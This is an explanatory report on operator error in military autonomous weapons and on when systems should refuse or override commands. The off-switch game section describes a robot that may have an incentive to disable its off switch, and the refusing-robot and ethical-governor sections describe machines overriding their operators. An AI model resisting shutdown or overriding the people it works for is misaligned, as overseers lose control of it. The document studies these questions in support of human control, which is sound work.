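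The vehicles may also need data about one another. Off California, a drone boat stalled and another ran over it. If a stalled boat broadcasts its position and condition, the system can warn the other boats' operators and show them which boat to stop.

### Confirming that the correction arrived

After the operator presses "lock", the screen should show separately whether the console has sent the command, whether the boat has received it and whether the boat has carried it out. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the unlit light to mean that it was shut, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. The boat should therefore use a sensor on the lock, rather than a record of the command, to confirm "locked".

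When no confirmation arrives, the operator can't tell whether the command or the reply was lost. Suppose each transmission has a 90% chance of getting through. The command fails to arrive 10% of the time, and in another 9% of cases it arrives but the reply is lost. The operator therefore sees no confirmation 19% of the time, and in nearly half of those cases the boat has received the command. Asking the boat to confirm again helps, but some uncertainty remains because the last message in any exchange can be lost.

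An operator who gets no reply will naturally press the button again, so repeating a command has to be safe. Repeating "lock" is safe because a locked boat stays locked. But if a single button switches the lock on and off, a second press releases the lock when the first press worked and only the reply was lost. Until the boat reports that it is locked, the towboat's captain should be told that it may still start, and he should get his own all-clear before he takes up the tow.

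## When a system may refuse or override a mistaken command

A clear warning does not help an operator who is unconscious or so sure of the target that he dismisses it. The system must then carry out a command that is probably wrong, refuse it, or override it.

Suppose an officer means to destroy a bridge but enters the next one upstream, where refugees are crossing. If the software detects the error, it has four possible responses. It can ask the officer to confirm the command, and let the drone proceed if he says yes. It can hold the command until another source confirms it, such as a colleague who looks up the original target request. It can refuse, so that the drone won't attack this bridge whatever the officer answers. Or it can act against the command, for instance by turning round a drone already on its way. Asking again takes a few seconds. Turning the drone round takes the decision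 away from the officer altogether, and does the most harm if he was right.

### Refusing to attack and refusing to stop

A designer can let a weapon refuse some orders to attack. If a drone wrongly refuses to attack a bridge, for example, the bridge will usually still be there an hour later. But the designer should make the weapon obey every order to stop, even from one person who gives no reason, because nobody can undo the result of an attack that it wrongly refuses to break off.

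In air defence, however, people can also die because a system refuses to fire, or because an operator stops a ship's gun after mistaking an incoming missile for a returning jet. This risk is a good reason not to let every doubt block a shot, but it doesn't justify letting the gun ignore its stop button. The operator may have just heard on the radio that a friendly jet is approaching, and a stop button that the software can override gives no protection against the software's errors. The gun should stop, display "missile 12 seconds away" and let the operator resume firing with one press.

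Stopping also has to leave the weapon in a safe state, because a drone that responds to a stop command by cutting its engine over a crowded market may fall and kill someone.

### The F-16's collision avoidance system

The best-documented system for overriding a military operator is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fielding it on the F-16 in autumn 2014. The system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin, the system scans the terrain around the projected path and starts the recovery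 "at the last instant".

The height at which a pull-out must start depends on the speed and angle of the dive. An aircraft pulling out of a dive follows roughly the arc of a circle. If its speed is *v* and its acceleration towards the centre is *a*, the radius is *v*²/*a*, and the aircraft loses (*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos *γ*) of height in pulling out of a dive at angle *γ*. At 250 metres a second and four times the acceleration of gravity, the radius is about 1,600 metres, so the aircraft loses about 210 metres pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 800 metres pulling out of a 60-degree one. If it has to roll upright first, it loses another 125 metres for each second of the roll in the 30-degree dive, or 217 metres in the 60-degree one.

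The system waits because fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose. A pilot 20 seconds from a hillside is probably about to turn, but one who still hasn't pulled up a second before the point of no return has almost certainly lost consciousness or lost track of the ground. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, says the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. The developers ranked not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, since pilots would probably switch off a system that kept interfering.

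Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It also states that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% is a developer's claim, and a count of saves doesn't show how often the system took control needlessly. Even so, these saves are far more evidence than exists for any system that overrides a mistaken attack.

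Some of these saves did not override a mistaken command. Popular Science describes two over a Nevada training range in which the pilots had blacked out from the force of a manoeuvre and were no longer giving deliberate commands, so the system had little to override. It activated about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* describes a case closer to operator error. In June 2020 an F-22 pilot over Alaska became disoriented and lost control, and the F-22's version of the system prevented a crash.

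### Why weapons can't easily copy it

Auto GCAS doesn't need information about the pilot's plans, because pilots almost never intend to hit the ground. Weapon operators usually do intend an attack, so software can't detect an error just by predicting that a missile will hit a building, and would also have to determine that it was the wrong building.

The remedy is also simpler for an aircraft. Pulling up is nearly always safe and takes a few seconds, and then the pilot can carry on. Blocking a ship's defensive fire for a few seconds may mean losing the ship. Even preventing collisions between aircraft, which the Air Force has also worked on, is harder than avoiding the ground, because pilots fly close together on purpose.

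The nearest equivalents in weapons are safeguards against outcomes that nobody wants. Many torpedoes, for instance, shut down if they turn back towards the vessel that fired them. A guided bomb could similarly reject the position of the controller directing it as a target.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has proposed an "ethical governor", a program that blocks unlawful attacks. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon's controls. It holds a list of prohibitions, such as attacking near a cultural landmark, and a list of obligations, such as engaging enemy convoys inside a marked zone. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It then searches for the combination of weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the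 attack if that harm is still too great relative to the target's importance.

Requiring an obligation gives some protection against slips. If the mission covers convoys in one valley and the operator selects a bridge in the next, the governor blocks the attack even though the bridge may be a lawful target. But if the operator entered the wrong valley when setting up the mission, the governor restricts attacks to that valley.

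Arkin's team built a prototype of the governor and tested it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, it found a release point that spared a hospital and an apartment building, though the strike might have killed the people in a nearby taxi. The weapon data were hypothetical, and the team assumed that the aircraft could identify targets accurately. That assumption excludes much of the problem of operator error. If everyone has mislabelled a farmer as an infiltrator, attacking him might break none of the governor's rules.

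Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, add a "responsibility advisor" that explains the rules to operators and handles their overrides. One operator can stop an attack instantly without giving a reason, using a control that Arkin compared to "a big red button" in *Communications of the ACM*. To make the weapon fire against the governor's decision, two people must authorise it, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off every rule the attack would break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wise to leave out the override to fire, so that the system can only err by not firing. This seems right for a strike drone, but a ship's crew might not survive if its weapons wrongly failed to fire.

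The override logic they give combines the governor's decision and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator presses stop. A moment later the governor detects a hospital and withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it now reverses a refusal, and the weapon may fire. The two-person rule should prevent this if the programmers apply it properly, but a separate stop signal that can only prevent firing would be safer.

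The team built only part of the advisor and demonstrated the advice it gives before a mission. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. They did not test whether such advice makes operators follow the rules more closely, leaving that for later experiments.

### A robot that gives its reasons

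*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a robot that can reject spoken commands. It lists five conditions for accepting one: the robot knows how to do the task, it is physically able to do it, it can do it now, its relationship to the speaker obliges it to, and the task breaks no rule.

In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot called Nao stood near the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused, explaining that its sonar detected no support ahead. The person repeated the command, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The promise counted as an exception to the safety rule, so the robot walked when the person gave the command a third time.

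By giving its reason, the robot showed the person what to look at, but it had no way to check the person's promise. If an operator could release a weapon by typing "the school has closed", he could do so while wrongly believing it was true. The system should therefore ask for evidence it can compare with another source, such as a dated image.

The robot worked in a few staged interactions, but Briggs and Scheutz acknowledged that they had not yet evaluated it systematically. They had also hand-coded how it chose its explanations in particular cases. A later paper by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, still calls such rejection dialogues "rudimentary".

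Researchers also disagree about which refusals a person should be able to override. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) would let users override a refusal that protects only the user, or one based on law or ethics if the user accepts liability. They would not allow this when the refusal protects bystanders, who can't consent to the risk. The position paper offers no system to test, and its scheme would be hard to apply to weapons. An attack is supposed to endanger whatever is at the target, so the designer would first have to specify which people and places the refusal protects.

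### How sure the system should be

A system can decide whether to hold a command by comparing the cost of a delay with the cost of an error. Let *q* be the chance that the command is wrong, *D* the cost of delaying a correct command and *W* the cost of carrying out a wrong one. Carrying out the command at once has an expected cost of *qW*. If a hold always exposes an error, holding has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*D*. The system should therefore hold when

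(1 − *q*)*D* < *qW*, which means *q* > *D*/(*D* + *W*).

If *W* is 100 times *D*, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

When a delay does this little harm, it can be right to hold a command that is 98% likely to be correct. A flag from the broad detector described earlier, whose flags are right 1.9% of the time, would justify a hold. In air defence, a delay could do as much harm as a wrong shot, which would raise the probability of error needed to justify a hold to 50%.

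If the person who confirms the command catches only a share *c* of errors, the threshold for holding rises to *D*/(*D* + *cW*). The system could instead refuse outright, but when the command was correct it would lose the whole attack, a loss of *L*. Refusing is better than holding when *q* exceeds (*L* − *D*)/[(*L* − *D*) + (1 − *c*)*W*]. The table assumes *D* is 1, *L* is 20 and *W* is 100.

| Errors that the confirmer catches | Hold if the chance of error is above | Refuse if it is above |
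|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | Never |
| 90% | 1.1% | 66% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 28% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 17% |

Refusing a command outright makes most sense when a second person reviewing it is unlikely to notice the error. If the reviewer would usually catch it, holding the command for review prevents nearly as much harm and loses far fewer valid attacks.

Repeated needless holds raise *D*. A colleague with five commands waiting takes longer to reach each one, and a commander who expects delays may stop using the weapon for urgent targets. Suppose each needless hold adds 2% to the original *D*. After 50 of them, *D* has doubled and the threshold has risen from about 1% to about 2%, so a flag from the broad detector no longer justifies a hold. That detector raises 53 false flags for every real one, so this could happen after it has caught only one error. If people also start confirming without looking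 and catch only half the errors, the threshold rises to nearly 4%.

### Two models of deferring to a fallible person

The threshold is only as reliable as the system's estimate of *q*. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have used two mathematical models to study when a machine should defer to a person rather than rely on its own estimate.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers a robot that is unsure how much an action would benefit a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. The paper proves that if the person always makes the best choice, waiting is never worse than the other options. Waiting is strictly better if, by the robot's estimate, the action could be either good or bad.

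Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person who is always right is worth 6, because the person blocks the action when it is bad. If the person is right with probability *r*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6*r* − 4(1 − *r*), which is more than 2 when *r* is above 60%. In this simple case, the robot should defer to anyone who is more likely to be right than it is.

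In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person realistically, as someone who errs mostly when little is at stake. The robot then has more reason to defer when it is less certain of what the person wants, and less reason when the person is more erratic. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other kinds of belief and human error. It notes that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

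If a weapon with an overconfident recogniser decided for itself whether to accept a stop command, it would be hardest to stop when it was confidently wrong. The stop command should therefore bypass the software that judges targets.

The proof assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the person, that waiting has no downside, and that the person is its only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if other sources were available, the robot might have an incentive to disable its off switch, consult them and then decide for itself. In air defence, waiting also has serious downsides.

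In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that takes a series of orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever best fits that estimate, even if it differs from the latest order. They prove that a robot with the best possible estimate does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If the person isn't perfectly rational, it does better, but only by sometimes disobeying.

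This result depends on the robot having a correct model of what the person might care about. In simulations, robots whose models left out something that mattered disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than robots that always obeyed. If a weapon's software weighs a target's military value and the danger to civilians but cannot account for negotiations, it might treat an order to spare an enemy headquarters as an error, even though the commander knows that negotiators are inside.

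Milli and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a robot's model is missing relevant factors. The robot obeys every order at first, for ten orders in their simulation, and tests whether each one fits its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. A weapon's developer could do something similar by running the refusal software silently during exercises and asking crews about every command it would have refused. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience.

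Both models measure success by what the person wants. They can show that a robot serves its operator better by sometimes disobeying, but they can't show whether it should obey an operator who cares too little about civilians.

### Who should have the last word

The main argument for leaving the final decision to a person is that they may know something the software can't represent, such as the negotiation at the headquarters. An enemy could also exploit automatic refusals, for instance by broadcasting a false airliner code to stop a battery from firing. If every weapon runs the same software, a single error in its rules could make them all refuse at once. Lin and colleagues list the refusal of "an otherwise-legitimate order" among the risks of military robots.

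However, if the operator who gave the order can always lift the refusal alone, the refusal is only a confirmation prompt. That operator may be unconscious, as the pilots in Nevada were, or may be the one person who can't see the error. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that operators might also use an override to protect themselves at other people's expense.

The case for letting a human overrule the system is strongest when the system's objection to a command depends on judgement or on information from outside the system, and weaker when it depends on something the machine measures better than a person can, such as an aircraft's distance from a mountain. Even in that case, a conscious F-16 pilot can cancel an automatic recovery.

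For a planned strike, it is probably best to let the system refuse and to require a second person to lift the refusal after checking a source the operator didn't use. That person should be able to see the system's reason for refusing and should not be under pressure from the operator to agree. If there is no time to find a second person, as may happen in air defence, the system should hold fire only under conditions the crew agreed beforehand, such as an aircraft flying in an airliner corridor, and the crew should be able to lift the hold with a single action.

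## What rules and standards require, and how designs are tested

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. This requirement doesn't ensure that the weapon will catch operator errors, because its only record of the operator's intentions is what somebody entered. If an officer enters the wrong bridge, the weapon can destroy it without breaking any limit.

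### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive applies to armed systems but not to mines or unarmed vehicles, so it probably didn't cover the drone boats in Channel Islands Harbor. The following paragraphs bear most directly on operator error.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Errors it might reduce |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a.(3)(a) | Trained operators can readily understand the interface, for instance because it shows which actions are theirs and which the system will perform | Mode errors and lapses |
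| 1.2.a.(3)(b) | The interface gives "transparent feedback on system status" | Mode errors, and trust in a failed sensor |
| 1.2.a.(3)(c) | Operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions | Accidental activation, and stopping too late |
| 2.9.b.(7) | The armed services certify that operators have had training in the system and the rules for its use | Mistakes about targets |
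| 2.9.b.(8) | The services periodically review whether training gives operators an understanding of the system's limits | Over-trust |

The interface requirements are sensible but set no measurable standard, such as a minimum text size or a maximum time to find the stop control. A lenient reviewer might have accepted the small green text on the McCain's consoles as feedback on status.

No paragraph specifically requires the system to detect operator error, but two come close. One requires weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures, and the glossary lists human error among the causes of failure. But it defines failure as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as designed, so a drone that flies accurately to a mistyped coordinate has performed as designed.

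The glossary then defines minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A slip that sends a drone to the wrong house clearly qualifies. A mistake is harder to classify. The soldier who shoots the farmer intends to hit that figure, but his commander presumably didn't intend to attack farmers.

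The other paragraph applies the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". A programme manager could take this as a reason to check operators' entries, but could also satisfy it with software that monitors the weapon's own behaviour.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons from this review if they defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, an operator supervises them, and they target equipment rather than people. Patriot and Phalanx would probably be exempt, even though Patriot's automatic mode contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing, interfaces and training.

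A newer text may have replaced these paragraphs. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was therefore 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision to American targeting doctrine that also anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. With such systems, more operators would be able to veto actions but would not need to approve them, so more of their errors would be failures to intervene. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

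### Console standards and British policy

The US military's human engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, deals more directly with wrong entries. Its 1999 edition, since replaced by newer ones, requires software to check entries for validity, sequence, completeness and range. Users must be able to correct an error without retyping everything else, and must confirm critical entries before the system acts on them. Error messages must be specific and explain how to recover.

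These requirements to detect errors cover only those visible in the entry itself, such as the missing altitude at Fort Drum. The standard also binds a manufacturer only as far as the contract applies it.

Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, implements five ethical principles for military AI that the ministry adopted in 2022. One is that the relevant people must understand an AI system and its outputs. This principle goes beyond training by requiring designers to build in the means for that understanding. It mainly addresses over-trust and automation surprise, because an operator who fully understands a system can still press the wrong button.

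### Legal review and the duty to call off an attack

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review new weapons and determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention operators, interfaces or training. According to the 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reviewers should consider a weapon's normal expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse.

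Whether a review has to consider operator error therefore depends on whether the error is part of normal use. If crews in trials leave a weapon in the wrong mode once in 50 sessions, it's hard to call that unforeseeable misuse. But a reviewer needs trial data to make this argument, and one who sees only the weapon's specifications will assume that people use it correctly.

The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews. These reviews may become quicker for some weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 that gives lawyers ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information. The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside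 the risk of using the weapon, which makes sense for a base under attack. But ten days is too short to order new crew trials, so lawyers would have to rely on the results of earlier ones.

Article 57 of the same protocol comes closer to a duty to correct errors. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. The article doesn't require the weapon to make such an error apparent. The drones that flew into Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, so the duty to cancel had little practical effect after launch. The duty to take precautions still applied to the decision to launch them.

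### The talks in Geneva

A new treaty could close some of these gaps. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose existing protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

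In its 2023 report, the group had already asked states to limit a weapon's targets, area and duration where necessary, and to give operators appropriate training and instructions. Under a separate, nonbinding political declaration that the United States launched the same year, states should train people who use military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration doesn't call for any particular design to reduce that bias.

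The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. According to Anews, the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop".

Brazil, Austria and New Zealand were among seven countries that had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that more than 100 states favoured a treaty and that Ukraine supported or could accept one. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The convention decides by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block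 the stronger mandate.

The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. It pointed to 163 states that had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations in October. The resolution calls for "an instrument" without specifying whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out the group's joint request with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

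Other large military powers took positions in between. Outlook India reports that China has supported negotiations within the convention and says relevant weapons must stay under human control, while India prefers to regulate the use and effects of autonomous weapons rather than ban military AI outright.

A ban on weapons that target people would rule out sentry guns that fire at intruders by themselves, and so remove the risk that a soldier leaves one in automatic mode. Limits on area and duration would reduce the damage from many other errors. But neither would require a weapon to flag a mistyped coordinate, so a state could accept every restriction the ICRC wants and still field a weapon that handles wrong entries badly.

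### Whether a misled operator can be guilty of a war crime

Criminal law might give operators a reason to check more carefully. The legal scholar Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, imagines a drone that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy vehicle and an operator who trusts the identification. In one version the operator approves the attack, and in the other the operator could veto it but doesn't.

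Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, an operator commits the crime of attacking civilians only if they know there are civilians in the target area and intend to attack them. An operator who believes a drone that wrongly identifies civilians as a military target doesn't know this, so automation bias will usually rule out a conviction. The operator's belief must be honest but need not be reasonable, although a court may infer that an absurd belief wasn't honest. An operator who meant to attack one civilian and hit another would not have this defence.

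Coco considers several ways around the problem and finds that most fail. Another scholar, Tim McFarland, has proposed that courts treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but the court has not adopted this reading, and an operator who avoided the truth might still not intend to attack civilians. The separate crime of causing excessive civilian harm requires the accused to have actually judged the harm excessive, which a trusting operator hasn't done. Prosecuting the commander is also difficult because, on the usual view, commanders answer for crimes by human subordinates, and here the operator may have committed none.

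Some courts have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking the risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this standard to attacks on civilians. It would cover an operator who approved an attack despite suspecting that the recogniser was wrong, but it might not cover one who trusted the recogniser too completely to doubt it. Greater over-trust therefore has the odd effect of weakening the case against the operator.

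Negligence avoids this result because it depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider an offence based on negligence, or even one that requires no guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. He also recommends better training, interfaces that make the machine's errors easier to detect, and a rule that operators explain why they approved an attack or chose not to veto it. This rule suits a planned strike better than a ship's defence, where a missile might arrive before the operator finishes explaining.

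Coco cites experiments in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, but notes that the finding is disputed. Fear of prosecution might also make operators hide near misses or reject good advice. A negligence offence would therefore work best if the court also considered how other crews perform. If half of trained crews approve the same wrong target in testing, a prosecutor will struggle to show that one operator fell far below a reasonable standard, and the court should probably ask who fielded the weapon.

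### Trials with real crews

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt. Before fielding, officials must also verify that the interface and training let operators use appropriate judgment. After a software change, testers must identify any new operating states. If the change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need new operational tests. These checks could catch mode errors, because an update that adds a mode can make a crew's old habits dangerous. But the directive lets test officials decide how many crews to use and what should go wrong during the trial.

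Tests should use ordinary crews rather than the developer's experts, and the scenario should differ from what the crews have practised, since Patriot crews had trouble in tests when events did not follow the script. Testers can plant errors, for example by changing one digit in a coordinate before the crew receives it or by leaving the console in the previous shift's mode. They then record whether anyone notices, how long it takes and whether the correction works. The hardware should be unable to fire, because a planted error can be dangerous if the weapon is live, and a Taiwanese crew has already launched a missile during a drill.

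A failed sensor makes a good test because crews have repeatedly trusted equipment that wasn't working. Testers could disable the IFF without telling the crew and send a friendly aircraft towards them. If the crew fires, the testers can find out whether the display failed to show the fault or the crew saw it and fired anyway.

Designs also need testing with tired crews. In a 1997 experiment, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found that people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly at a tracking task as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. A trial that starts at nine in the morning with rested sailors is weak evidence of how a crew would perform on a watch like the McCain's. Time pressure is easier to create than fatigue, but it should match the time operators would have with the real weapon, after accounting for delays in the radio link.

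Planting too many errors in a test makes a crew look better at catching them than it is. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Crews who know that testers have planted an error in every other mission will search harder than crews on their two-hundredth uneventful mission. Airports deal with this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags during ordinary screening, and an armed force could similarly plant errors in routine exercises.

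### How many trials are enough

A test with no harmful errors puts only an upper limit on the error rate. If a harmful error occurs in a share *p* of missions, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 100 trials without a harmful error, the true rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials.

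A single harmful error raises the number of trials required to about 4,700. A good weapon can also easily fail a test that requires 3,000 trials without a harmful error.

| True rate of harmful errors | Chance of 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90% |

A weapon three times as safe as the standard requires would thus fail the test nearly two-thirds of the time. The requirement also applies to only one set of conditions. To get the same assurance for every combination of rested or tired crews, working or failed sensors, and ample or short time, testers need eight sets of trials, or 24,000 trials in all.

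Trials with people are rarely independent either. Suppose 30 crews each run 100 trials. A crew that has misunderstood the mode display will probably repeat its error, while another crew may never make it. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew and *ρ* measures how alike a crew's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even if *ρ* is only 0.05, the 3,000 trials provide only about as much evidence as 500 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 170. Using more crews with fewer trials each would give better evidence, but every new crew needs training.

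Testers can reduce the number of trials needed by planting errors. Suppose operators make 20 errors in 2,000 ordinary missions, counting both caught and uncaught errors. The 95% upper bound on their error rate is about 1.5%. If the system and crew also catch all of 300 planted errors, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives a rate of uncaught errors below about 1 in 6,900, with at least 90% confidence. This takes 2,300 trials, whereas showing it directly would take about 16,000 missions without an uncaught error. The calculation holds only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as genuine ones, and a wrong digit is usually much easier to catch than a wrong belief about a target.

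Developers can do some of this testing in software, without a crew. For example, they can run input checks overnight on every command from past exercises. A simulated operator, however, makes only the errors that somebody programmed.

### Monitoring and test staff

Since no affordable trial can demonstrate very low error rates, much of the evidence has to come from weapons in service. An army that flies 10,000 missions a year gets more trials than any test range can offer, if it records the errors its crews caught as well as those that did harm. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring after fielding, but this may not always happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey in which the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, questioned officials on ten military AI projects. Six had identified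 risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The ten are a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

The Pentagon also has fewer people to oversee tests. Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic trials, judges whether the weapons the office oversees have met them and approves the test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said the cut would remove duplication and save money. The services run most operational tests, so trials can continue with a smaller office. But the services also want the weapons, and the office has about half as many people to question how they design trials, such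 as a decision to test only with rested crews.
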